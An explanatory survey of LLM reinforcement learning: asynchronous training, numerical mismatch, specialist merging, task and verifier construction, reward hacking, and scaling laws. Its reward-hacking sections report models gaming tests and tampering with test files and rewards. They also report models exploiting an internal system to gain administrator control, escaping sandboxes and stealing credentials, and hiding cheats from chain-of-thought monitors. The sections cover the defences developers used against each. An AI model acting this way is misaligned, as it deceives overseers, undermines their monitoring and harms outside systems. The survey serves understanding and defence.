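There is no agreed limit on staleness. Zhou and colleagues typically had their inference machines load every sixteenth version of the model and let the trainer use attempts up to 32 versions old. *COPC* (2026) reports stable training with attempts 64 steps old, using a method that corrects the advantages as well as the token weights. The method ran 1.7 times as fast as PPO on an alternating schedule. On a search task, however, most of the other asynchronous methods in the comparison collapsed late in training.

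*Stable Asynchrony* (2026) tested several ways of limiting the ratios on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with attempts 12 steps old. These limits delayed collapse in some settings but did not reliably prevent it. In a separate test, a very low learning rate made training more stable, but the model learned more slowly and ended up less accurate.

### Why the same weights give different probabilities

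The inference software and the trainer can produce different results even with the same weights. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, but adding 1 + 1 to 256 gives 258. The inference software and the trainer divide their calculations differently, so they do millions of such additions in different orders.

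Mixture-of-experts models make the problem worse. In these models, many layers contain a large set of small subnetworks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. MAI-Thinking-1 uses 8 of 512 experts in each of these layers. When two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one the router picks, which changes the rest of the calculation.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example of this mismatch from a competition problem. The inference software continued "The problem states" with "that", while the trainer's most likely continuation, with the same weights, was a colon and a line break. Most tokens had nearly identical probabilities in both programs, but some differed by a factor of almost three.

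To test whether such differences matter, the researchers built inference software that reproduces the trainer's probabilities exactly. They then trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model twice, once with this software and once with standard software. They used each batch for only one update, so stale data could not explain a difference between the runs. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME exam reached 53% with the exact software, but with the standard software it began to fall after step 280, dropping from 29% to 7%.

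Mismatch alone can therefore ruin a run. The experiments used only mathematics problems, and matching the programs exactly slows inference, so most large runs reduce the mismatch instead of removing it.

### Reducing the disagreement

Higher numerical precision helps keep training stable. Microsoft AI used bfloat16 for both generation and training after finding that lower-precision formats gave larger disagreements between the two and less stable training. Reflection AI used 32-bit numbers for three sensitive parts of Beam, including the router and the final layer that scores the vocabulary.

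Both companies also used routing replay. The inference software records which experts the router chose for each token, and the trainer uses the same experts instead of choosing again. The trainer still calculates how much weight to give each one.

Another form of replay deals with how the model picks its tokens. Very unlikely tokens can derail a long attempt, so both runs used nucleus sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens, enough for their probabilities to reach a chosen total (99% for Beam and 97% for MAI-Thinking-1), and rescales those probabilities to sum to one. If a token has a probability of 49.5% and the kept tokens add up to 99%, the model picks it 50% of the time. A trainer that computes probabilities over the whole vocabulary would use 49.5%.

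The trainer therefore needs a record of which tokens remained available for sampling at each position. Microsoft found that without this record, updates to the excluded tokens could make training diverge within a few steps. It also found that foreign-language words in the chain of thought coincided with spikes in disagreement between inference and training. A reward for writing in English helped, and nucleus sampling was about as effective against isolated foreign words.

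Some disagreement remained in Beam after these measures. The KL divergence between the two programs' probabilities was 0.000087 just after a restart, when the attempts came from the current weights, compared with a median of 0.00022 during ordinary asynchronous training. Numerical disagreement was therefore equal to about 40% of the usual divergence, and staleness probably explains most of the rest.

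Importance weights can correct part of what remains. *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL* (2026) separates the two sources of error:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu_{\text{old}}} = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu_{\text{old}}} \times \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\text{old}}$ is the probability that the inference software gave a token using the old weights, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the trainer's probability with those same weights, and $\pi_\theta$ is the trainer's probability with the current weights. Suppose these are 20%, 22% and 33%. The software mismatch contributes a factor of 1.1 and staleness a factor of 1.5, which multiply to 1.65. With in-flight updates, the trainer may no longer have the old weights, so it cannot calculate the two factors separately.

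Using only one of these corrections is risky. The researchers who built the exact inference software also trained a small model with GRPO. When the trainer calculated the ratio from its own old probabilities, ignoring the mismatch, the reward eventually fell to almost zero. When it used the inference software's probabilities, the reward fell to about 0.4. With the exact software, the reward stayed near 0.93.

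The second failure occurs even though that ratio uses the probabilities that actually produced the attempt. The trainer still calculates each update with its own arithmetic, so the update may have a different effect in the inference software. In the first ten steps of a test on grade-school problems, 17.3% of token probabilities rose when the reward should have lowered them, or fell when it should have raised them.

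A combination of corrections came close to matching the exact software. It included a capped weight for the mismatch and rejected whole attempts whose total mismatch was too large. INTELLECT-3 used a related rule that ignored any token whose ratio fell outside the range from 0.5 to 5. Senghaas and colleagues say that uncorrected mismatch can crash a run several days after it starts.

All these rules discard some useful data. *Stale but Stable* (2026) reports that most tokens are close to the old policy and only a small share are far from it. If the same limit applies to every token, one tight enough to stop the unreliable few from harming training also slows learning from the reliable majority. Its method therefore tightens the limit only for tokens with an unusually large mismatch.

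### Merging the specialists

Developers who train specialists separately must then combine them into one model. Microsoft AI combined its three specialists through ordinary supervised fine-tuning on their attempts. Mathematics, science and competitive programming made up 56% of the examples but 89% of the tokens, because those attempts are long. Helpfulness and safety made up a third of the examples and only 2% of the tokens, but Microsoft found that the small token share did not weaken the model in those areas. A short final round of reinforcement learning improved safety and style. It had to include some mathematics and coding problems, because otherwise the model's reasoning slowly got worse.

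Beam had two specialists, one for reasoning and long tasks with tools, and one for conversation, instructions and safety. Reflection AI merged them by multi-teacher on-policy distillation, a method that Lambert traces to Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash. The student produces its own attempts, as in other on-policy distillation, and learns from one specialist's probabilities on each attempt. It gets no reward for correct answers at this stage.

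The reasoning specialist was the teacher for mathematics, coding and search, and the other specialist was the teacher for conversation and safety. For tasks that needed both specialists' skills, such as following instructions or working with long documents, the program chose a teacher at random for each attempt. Each training step used eight attempts at each of 512 tasks.

At each position *t*, the loss is the KL divergence over the whole vocabulary:

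$$D_t = \sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid s_t)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid s_t)}{\pi_T(v \mid s_t)}$$

where *v* runs over the possible next tokens, $s_t$ is the text so far, $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $\pi_T$ is the chosen teacher. The simpler form of on-policy distillation scores only the token that the student happened to write. Suppose there are two possible tokens, to which the student gives 60% and 40% and the teacher 90% and 10%. The simpler form gives an advantage of +0.41 if the student writes the first token and −1.39 if it writes the second. The full sum is 0.31 either way. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the simpler form gives noisy gradients and often makes training unstable.

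For Beam, comparing the whole vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens took about as long as scoring only the chosen tokens. Instead of sending that many numbers for every position, the system sends the teacher's much smaller internal result from just before its final layer, and the trainer reconstructs the probabilities from it.

The merged model kept most of what its teachers could do. It scored 96.9% on the 2026 AIME exam, compared with 97.3% for the reasoning specialist. On software engineering benchmarks, scores fell from 43.4% to 40.2% on DeepSWE but rose from 62.2% to 67.1% on SWE-Bench Pro. On a test of reasoning over long documents, the merged model scored 78.7%, slightly above the better of the two teachers.

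Fine-tuning was still necessary. Before distillation, Reflection trained the student on both specialists' fine-tuning data and on attempts the specialists had written. This alone did not recover the abilities of both specialists, but distillation closed most of the gap. Microsoft's simpler method may have worked for MAI-Thinking-1 because its specialists, data and final round of training were different, so the two reports do not show which method is better.

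Reflection also worried that the merged model might behave like one teacher or the other depending on how a request looked. It tested this by hiding difficult reasoning problems inside ordinary conversations. The model's reasoning was about as good as before, but models sometimes failed to follow small changes to the prompt, such as a request for a different output format.

DeepSeek relies on this kind of merging even more heavily. Its V4 models replaced the previous model's mixed-task reinforcement learning stage with distillation from more than ten specialist models. A later model kept the standard sequence of SFT, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation, with no new algorithms. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) attributes essentially all of that model's gains to larger, more varied and more easily verified sets of tasks and environments.

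## Where do tasks and rewards come from, and what happens when a reward can be cheated?

Good tasks for reinforcement learning take a lot of work to make. Each needs a problem that the current model can sometimes solve and a verifier that accepts correct solutions and rejects everything else. Verifiers make mistakes, and when an attempt exploits one, training reinforces that attempt as strongly as it would a real solution.

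### Questions with short answers

Questions with short, definite answers are the easiest tasks to check. For MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI collected such questions from textbooks, academic papers, forums, competition archives and vendors. Software converted scanned textbooks to text, a language model identified each question and answer, and a further step matched end-of-chapter exercises to the answer key at the back of the book.

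Other models remove questions that have no checkable answer. They also rewrite multiple-choice questions, which a model can get right by guessing, and proofs, which are hard to check without a stronger model as judge. Reflection AI similarly rewrites forum posts for Beam. For example, a request to derive the moment of inertia of a uniform disk becomes a request for the formula. Microsoft's collection has more than 5 million problems, including over 550,000 in its hardest portion.

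Listed answers are sometimes wrong, so Microsoft has models at four levels of ability attempt each question several times. If the strongest model rarely gives the listed answer, a judging model sees that answer and the strongest model's most common one in random order. Microsoft drops the question if the judge prefers the model's answer. Reflection AI drops questions on which a weak model does better than a strong one, because the listed answers to these are more likely to be wrong. Both checks may discard some valid questions that current models consistently get wrong.

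Even when the answer key is correct, a checker has to recognise the same answer in different forms. Reflection AI compares mathematical answers with SymPy, a program for symbolic algebra. Its first checker rejected a correct square root of 13 if the model wrote it in plain text rather than mathematical markup, and it accepted some wrong answers because it misread them. On science questions, judging models were inconsistent about accepting 3.51 m/s or 351 cm/s when the key gave 3.5 m/s. A model that took gravity as 9.81 m/s² could lose the reward because the key assumed 9.8. Reflection AI rewrote such questions to state the units, precision and constants.

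It also removed questions with easily guessed answers, such as yes-or-no questions and those whose answer is a very common value like 0, 1 or π. Such questions can teach the model to guess in its chain of thought instead of working the answer out. Reflection AI limited most final answers to 200 characters to prevent hedging.

Existing collections of math problems consist mostly of competition problems. To cover more of mathematics, Reflection AI had a model design graduate courses in 38 areas, such as measure theory and random matrix theory, and list several thousand concepts from them. The model then wrote questions that combined these concepts, solved each question, and revised any that had a one- or two-line shortcut.

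### Programming contests

Competitive programming problems come with test inputs and the outputs a correct program should produce. For Beam, the reward was 1 if the submitted program passed every test within the time limit and 0 otherwise. Microsoft AI collected 160,000 such problems and checked that known solutions passed all the tests.

A time limit that suits a fast language such as C++ may be impossible to meet in Python, so a correct solution can fail. Reflection AI therefore ran solutions in Python and restricted a problem to C++ if the Python version was unusually slow. About 70% of its problems were suitable for both languages.

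Beam could reliably solve about 10% of these problems at the start of training and about 70% by the end. The model learns nothing more from problems it always solves, so developers need a continuing supply of harder ones.

### Tasks from real software changes

Most software engineering tasks come from pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. When a developer fixes a bug and adds a test for it, the pull request contains a solution and part of a verifier, and a linked bug report describes the problem.

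Microsoft AI runs the project's tests twice on the code as it was before the fix. The first run adds only the developer's new tests, and the second adds the fix as well. Tests that fail in the first run and pass in the second, called fail-to-pass tests, check whether a solution fixes the bug. Tests that pass both times, called pass-to-pass tests, check whether a solution has broken something that used to work. Suppose a calendar program rejects 29 February. The developer's new test for that date fails on the old code and passes on the repaired code, while 40 older tests pass both times. To earn the reward, a model has to make the new test pass without breaking the other 40.

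Few pull requests are suitable for this.

| Stage | Pull requests left |
|---|---|
| Public pull requests on GitHub | 102 million |
| Accepted into the project, changing fewer than 15 files, with new tests and a linked issue | 4.87 million |
| An AI agent built a working environment | 2.08 million |
| At least one fail-to-pass test | 745,452 |
| Passed verification in the training system | 265,617 |

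About one pull request in 380 passed the filtering, and those that did came from 94,044 projects. In the last check, an empty change had to fail and the developer's fix had to succeed, each over several trials. Some correct fixes failed because the training machines had tighter limits on memory, time or network access. Microsoft also removed tasks whose test results varied between runs.

A task can pass all these checks and still be a poor one. Some issue descriptions are little more than "fix things", so the model has to guess what the tests require. Microsoft had an agent inspect each task and rewrite vague descriptions without giving away the solution. Microsoft also created new tasks in many of the environments that worked but had failed the later checks.

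Reflection AI used two agents to look for mismatches between a task's description and its tests. One looked for reasonable solutions that the tests would reject. The other listed the requirements before it saw the hidden tests, then tried to write an incomplete solution that passed those tests. The company also made larger tasks by deleting a whole feature from a working project, along with the feature's tests, and asking the model to rebuild it.

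### Choosing tasks for Beam

Across all subjects, Reflection AI started with several million tasks and kept nearly one million. It defined quality as the absence of noise in the reward, which means that the task must include everything the model needs, the verifier must reward only real solutions, and the same answer must always get the same score. For command-line tasks, a script containing the reference solution had to earn the full reward in all five trials, and a script that did nothing had to earn zero in all five.

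The model being trained should sometimes succeed at a task and sometimes fail, so the right difficulty depends on the model. But the success rate alone doesn't explain these results. A model may fail because a website is unreachable or a memory limit is too strict, or succeed because the question gives away the answer. Reflection AI discarded command-line tasks that a strong model never solved in a fixed number of attempts, although it acknowledged that repeated failure doesn't prove a task is broken.

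The company kept removing tasks throughout training, whenever the model's attempts revealed a new flaw. Open-source tasks were useful early on but needed extensive filtering once the model became strong. A verifier that is good enough for a weak model may therefore fail with a stronger one, which is more likely to find the gaps.

### Why cheating spreads during training

Suppose a model works honestly in 99% of its attempts at a hard task and solves it in a tenth of those. In the other 1% of attempts, it exploits a flaw in the tests and always passes. If training keeps only the rewarded attempts, each round changes the odds of cheating as follows:

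$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{success rate when cheating}}{\text{success rate when honest}}$$

The odds of cheating grow tenfold each round, so the share of attempts that cheat rises from 1% to 9%, then 50%, then 91%. On an easier task, where honest attempts succeed 90% of the time, the share would reach only 1.4% after three rounds. These figures assume that honest success rates stay fixed, but in practice they usually improve. The same repeated growth in the odds made rare worked solutions common in the experiment by Tsilivis and colleagues.

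The pressure to cheat is therefore greatest on hard tasks. On impossible tasks, only attempts that cheat earn a reward. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that environments where a model can cheat, or can succeed only by cheating, cause a disproportionate amount of misaligned behaviour. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which some models that did not cheat on standard tasks cheated on harder versions.

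Learned rewards also have flaws. OpenAI built a reward model to give its chatbot a "Nerdy" personality, but the reward model happened to give higher scores to responses that mentioned creatures such as goblins. Rogero recounts that the trained models began to mention goblins often, and that later models did the same after being fine-tuned on their outputs.

### Closing the loopholes

Microsoft AI had a language model review attempts at software tasks, and people checked the examples it flagged. They found three main ways of cheating, two of which involved looking up the developer's original fix. In some attempts, the model working on the task searched the internet for the fix, so Microsoft cut off network access or restricted it to what the task required. In others, it looked in the project's own history, so Microsoft deleted the record of all changes made after the task's starting point.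 Microsoft kept the earlier history because reading it is a normal part of a programmer's work.

The third way to cheat was to tamper with the tests. Microsoft hid the new tests until grading and restored any test files the model had edited. But the tests ran in the same container (an isolated copy of the software) where the model had been working, so the model could still alter the testing software. Microsoft relied on monitors and extra rules to catch this. Reflection AI instead copied only the submitted change into a separate environment for grading, so nothing else the model had altered could affect the result. Its early command-line tasks had used a shared environment, which proved too easy to cheat.

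Reflection AI also tested tasks before training. It gave an adversarial agent a list of known cheats and told it to earn the full reward with a wrong or incomplete solution. It left out any task where the agent succeeded. During training, a judging model examined the code of each submission that passed and cancelled the reward if it found a successful cheat.

A judge that cancels rewards becomes part of the verifier, so any cheating it misses still earns the reward. According to Rogero, researchers at Alibaba's Qwen team found that penalising known patterns reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. When they blocked certain GitHub commands, their agents tried others. Telling a model not to cheat is also unreliable. In a 2025 test by the evaluator METR, a model cheated in 80% of attempts, and the rate did not change when the prompt asked it not to cheat. Asking it to use only methods the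 task's designer intended raised the rate to 95%.

Models sometimes cheat by exploiting systems outside the task. Rogero recounts that OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for over two months in 2026, first to exchange messages and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July. The company removed the models' access and continued training, but within days the models found another way to communicate through the same system.

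In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on a model called Claude Mythos Preview. The model had started to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also added more and more disclaimers, which earned it a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic's problems came partly from volume. By spring, the company was producing environments faster than it could check them, so in April it froze all changes for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, for faults ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. Anthropic later found that its human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms.

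### Does cheating change other behaviour?

A model that learns to exploit tests may learn only tricks specific to tests, or it may become more willing to misbehave in general. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) tested this with coding environments from the company's own training. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes the design and repeats it with open models.

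MacDiarmid and colleagues taught a model about possible cheats, either by describing them in the prompt or by fine-tuning the model on invented articles and blog posts about them. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on coding tasks where the cheats worked, and tested it in unrelated situations. Rogero summarises the result as a drastic increase in deception, interference with monitors and sabotage of safety research. Further training with human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks.

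Another remedy, inoculation prompting, worked better. It adds a statement to the training prompt that exploiting the tests is acceptable. The model may still learn to cheat, but it does not learn to break a rule by cheating. Rogero notes that nobody fully understands why this works and that later research has found gaps in the protection. MacDiarmid and colleagues recommend inoculation prompting as one safeguard among several.

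The replication by Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, got less consistent results. They used four models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families and programming problems with deliberately weak tests. When the prompt described the cheats and told the models not to use them, every model learned to cheat in most runs. When the models had only read about the cheats in roughly 70,000 synthetic documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat but neither GPT-OSS model did.

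Models that learned to exploit loopholes did not always misbehave in unrelated situations. In the four Olmo runs that learned from documents, the average rate of misbehaviour across six tests was between 5.7% and 12.8%. Most of the increase came from one test of whether the model would frame a colleague, where the rate reached 65%. One Olmo model misbehaved clearly more often than a version that had the same training without the loopholes. The result for the other Olmo model was less clear, because its version without loopholes had also become slightly worse.

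The documents themselves may explain part of the effect. In two of the four models, misbehaviour increased after fine-tuning on the documents, before any reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues had not seen this in Anthropic's model. In a version of the experiment that combined the documents with hints in the prompt, the larger GPT-OSS model learned to cheat but misbehaved less often than before.

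Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, deliberately removed the defences and trained a large Claude model on 80 of Anthropic's own environments that they knew could be cheated. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the trained model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to obtain an answer key. It also tampered with its own reward and tried to get around safety monitoring. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack.

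The model appeared to misbehave only when there was an obvious grader and misbehaving would earn a high reward. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself or to gain reward beyond the task at hand. It had apparently learned to put the score ahead of other considerations without becoming malicious in general, which made the model very hard to identify in ordinary safety audits.

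Normal training may have much weaker effects. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports that most of Gemini's safety-related behaviour comes from pre-training and supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. The researchers did not expect this, and they caution that it may not apply to other models or later versions of Gemini. The two findings are compatible, since reinforcement learning could leave earlier behaviour largely intact when rewards are hard to cheat, but change it when the model cheats heavily.

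### Why developers avoid scoring the reasoning

Models often write about a cheat before they use it. According to Rogero, 72% of cheating attempts in Thaman's benchmark included an explicit justification in the chain of thought. A monitor that reads the reasoning can therefore catch much of the cheating, and developers could also add its verdict to the reward.

Suppose a hard task gives 1 point for passing the tests, and training deducts half a point if the model's reasoning mentions a cheat. Honest attempts succeed 10% of the time, so they earn 0.1 points on average. A successful cheat earns 0.5 points if the reasoning mentions it and 1 point if it doesn't, whereas without the deduction it would earn 1 point either way. The penalty therefore trains the model to leave cheats out of its reasoning and does little to encourage honest work.

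Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes this happening by accident in a small training run that was not used for any released model. The run's penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the written reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent over the run, but signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheats that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

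If cheating rose in line with those signs, there were 126 cheats at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned cheats would have increased from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have recorded a large improvement while cheating became more common. In a similar run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, although it comes from a single comparison.

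*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Anthropic avoids such penalties for the same reason, but in spring 2026 it found that some of its runs had accidentally trained on the chain of thought. It traced the problem to several configuration errors and added technical safeguards.

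Penalising the cheat itself does not create the same incentive. Reflection AI's judge examines the submitted code, so an attempt that cheats loses its reward whether or not the cheat appears in the reasoning. The reasoning then remains useful to a separate monitor that has no influence on training.

Developers also shape the chain of thought with language rewards and length penalties. Neither targets admissions of cheating, but a length penalty could still make a model leave them out.

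A model's chain of thought can also become misleading even when training does not penalize its content. Golechha and colleagues found that some models worked through a problem honestly in the chain of thought and then submitted a cheat anyway. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo model did this more often when training included a strong KL penalty for moving away from the reference model. The reference model would rarely write about cheating, so the penalty may discourage such text, but the experiment did not establish the cause.

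### What developers still cannot measure

Developers can count only the cheating they detect. If a monitor detects less of it, the model may be cheating less or hiding it better. Anthropic acknowledges that some flawed environments pass all its checks.

A model's chain of thought can also mislead the monitors that read it. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests that should have had no internet access. In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite clear evidence that they were real. When Anthropic later ran new monitors on the records, those that read the chain of thought missed this incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that no real harm was occurring. Anthropic's tests before release had also not revealed misalignment this severe.

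Anthropic could not trace the biased reasoning to a single cause in training. The reasoning appeared in some reinforcement learning runs but did not become more common as they progressed, which suggests that the rewards were not directly reinforcing it. Adding environments designed to teach good conduct made the biased reasoning less frequent.

It is also unclear whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero cites two comparisons in which they generally did, though one company's models were an exception in each, and a third in which they cheated less. The number of flawed environments needed to change a model's wider behaviour is also unknown. Qi and colleagues trained on environments chosen because they could be cheated, so their result provides little evidence about the effect of a few bad tasks among a million good ones.

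## What does more reinforcement learning compute buy?

Despite these problems, developers have sharply increased the compute they use for reinforcement learning. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) cites a more than tenfold increase from OpenAI's o1 to its successor, o3, and a similar increase between two versions of xAI's Grok. Lambert compares the two stages of training for three other models in GPU-hours (one GPU running for one hour).

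| Model | Pre-training GPU-hours | Reinforcement learning GPU-hours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | about 0.05 |
| Beam (October 2026) | under 4.1 million | about 7.1 million | over 1.7 |
| Inkling 2 Small (November 2026) | about 0.11 million (estimate) | about 0.44 million | about 4 (estimate) |

The figures for Beam are based on Reflection AI's report that pre-training took just under four weeks on 6,144 GPUs. The ratio for Inkling 2 Small is less certain because its developer, Thinking Machines Lab, reports that pre-training took under three days but not how many GPUs it used. Lambert assumes about 1,500.

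Inkling's ratio is high mainly because its pre-training was so short. Its reinforcement learning run took about a sixteenth as many GPU-hours as Beam's. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) credits the model's gains partly to more efficient pre-training.

Companies' overall use of computing has shifted in the same direction. Lambert reproduces a chart from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that shows the combined computing of Anthropic and OpenAI. Pre-training's share falls from 67% in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while the share for post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, rises from 5% to 55%. The figures for the later quarters are estimates.

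### GPU time and arithmetic

Lambert notes that GPU-hours overstate reinforcement learning's share of the arithmetic, because the GPUs spend much of a run generating text. In pre-training, a GPU processes many tokens of existing text at once. In generation, it must finish one token of an attempt before starting the next, and it rereads the model's weights from memory at each step. It therefore spends much of its time moving data instead of doing arithmetic.

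The published figures allow a rough estimate of Beam's training compute. Wolfe's *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs* gives the usual approximation that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Two of those are for the forward pass, which is the only part that generation needs. Beam uses 23.4 billion parameters for each token and was pre-trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, so pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Each token in a reinforcement learning attempt takes about eight operations per parameter, two to generate it and six to train on it.

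For the two stages to use equal arithmetic, Beam's 100 million attempts would have had to average about 180,000 tokens each. That seems too long for attempts with a median duration of 12 minutes, so pre-training probably still took more of Beam's arithmetic. (The estimate ignores the work of looking back over earlier text, which makes long attempts more expensive.)

### An S-shaped curve

Developers can plan their spending on compute better if small experiments predict the results of large ones. Small experiments have reliably predicted pre-training results for years. Test loss falls as a power of compute, and developers fit this law to a series of small models before training a large one. Reflection AI found that its fit for Beam held across four orders of magnitude of compute.

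Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for something comparable in reinforcement learning. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems, of which they held back 1,000. Every 100 steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of the held-back problems. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, its pass rate followed an S-shaped curve:

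$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_C$ is the pass rate after *C* units of compute, and $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start. *A* is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the run has made half its total gain, and *B* determines how steeply the curve rises around that point.

Suppose a run starts at a pass rate of 0.2 and has a ceiling of 0.6, an exponent *B* of 1 and a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours. The pass rate is 0.40 after 1,000 GPU-hours, 0.564 after 10,000 and 0.596 after 100,000. The first tenfold increase in compute raises the pass rate by about 16 percentage points, and the second raises it by only about 3.

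The formula also shows how a small experiment can mislead. A second recipe with a midpoint of 300 GPU-hours and a ceiling of 0.5 would lead the first after 1,000 GPU-hours, at 0.43 against 0.40, but trail it after 10,000, at 0.49 against 0.56. Khatri and colleagues found real cases of this. For example, small batches did better than large ones early in training but levelled off lower.

### What moves the ceiling?

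Some choices changed the ceiling substantially. Computing the model's final layer with 32-bit numbers, which reduces the mismatch between the inference software and the trainer, raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A method called CISPO also raised the ceiling by a large margin over a version of GRPO with an increased upper clipping limit. GRPO's clipping usually drops tokens whose probability ratio has moved too far, whereas CISPO caps the ratio and uses it as a weight, so those tokens still contribute.

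Longer attempts also raised the ceiling, though they slowed progress at first. Larger batches and a larger model raised it as well. Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model, overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute.

Other choices mostly changed how quickly a run reached its ceiling. Runs with in-flight updates reached about the same ceiling as runs that generated separate batches, but much sooner. Three ways of scaling the advantages, including those of GRPO and Dr. GRPO, gave similar results.

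The two groups are not cleanly separated. The researchers combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then reversed one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours each. Most of these runs reached nearly the same ceiling. Three repeats of the full recipe suggested an error of about ±0.02 in the ceiling. Going back to the older clipping method, for example, mainly lowered the exponent, from 2.01 to 1.77. The 32-bit final layer made little difference to the small model once the other changes were in place, although it still helped Scout.

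A low fitted ceiling on performance may reflect unstable training more than a limit on what the model can learn. If either of two changes is enough to stabilize training, each can appear to raise the ceiling when tested alone, yet seem unnecessary when the other is present.

### How strong was the test of the forecast?

For the main test, Khatri and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000, leaving out roughly the first 1,500 because the earliest results made the fit unstable. The second half of the run closely followed the prediction. For Scout, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours remained accurate up to 45,000.

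These forecasts extrapolate by factors of two and about three, far less than the range over which pre-training laws have held. Forecasting is also fairly easy near a ceiling. In the worked example, going from 50,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours adds less than half a percentage point, so a forecast of no change would look accurate.

The forecasts are more useful for choosing between recipes. Khatri and colleagues fitted curves to several published recipes and then ran each recipe for longer. Stable recipes, such as ScaleRL and the one from the Chinese company MiniMax, stayed close to their curves. The method works only for recipes that remain stable, because a smooth curve cannot predict a collapse.

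The curve also describes validation scores on problems from the same collection as the training problems. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME exam rose with the validation score, but in runs with small batches, scores on other benchmarks stagnated while the validation score kept improving.

### Other scaling laws

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, fitted a law with no ceiling. They trained Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters with GRPO on about 50,000 mathematics problems. The share of test problems that a model got wrong, *L*, followed a power law:

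$$\log L = -k(N)\log C + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

*N* is the size of the model, *E* sets its starting level, and *k* is its learning efficiency. If *k* is 0.1, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the error rate by 0.79, so 50% becomes 40% and then 32%. Larger models learn more efficiently, but *k* approaches a limit, $K_{\max}$, as they grow, and the gain from added size was already shrinking above 32 billion parameters. With little compute, the 32-billion-parameter model beat the 72-billion one because it could take more training steps. The same form also fitted Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

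In principle, this law conflicts with Khatri's, because a power law lets the error rate fall towards zero while a ceiling of 0.6 keeps it above 40%. But the two studies cover very different amounts of compute. Tan and colleagues' plots run to roughly 10²⁰ operations, which would take about 125 GPU-hours at the average rate of Beam's pre-training, or about 600 at a fifth of that rate. Khatri and colleagues left out more compute than that from the start of each fit, so Tan's runs may have ended before a ceiling became visible.

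Developers who are short of good problems can reuse the ones they have, within limits. In one study that kept the total amount of training fixed, using each problem up to 25 times did not significantly harm the final score, but the model overfitted at 100 repetitions.

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked in *IsoCompute Playbook* how to divide a fixed budget. The total attempts in a run equal the problems per batch times the attempts per problem times the number of updates. With 32 problems per batch, a budget of about a million attempts allows 4,096 updates with 8 attempts per problem, or 64 updates with 512. Their experiments used three models and about 120,000 GPU-hours.

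The best number of attempts per problem rose with the compute budget and then stopped rising. Training with few attempts per problem improved the model quickly but levelled off early, while training with many kept improving it for longer. On problems the starting model solved 30 to 60% of the time, 512 attempts remained best at the largest budgets, although the researchers tried up to 2,048. On problems it solved at most about 6% of the time, the best number stopped rising sooner. Cheng and colleagues expected such a limit, because extra attempts at the same problems cannot replace new problems.

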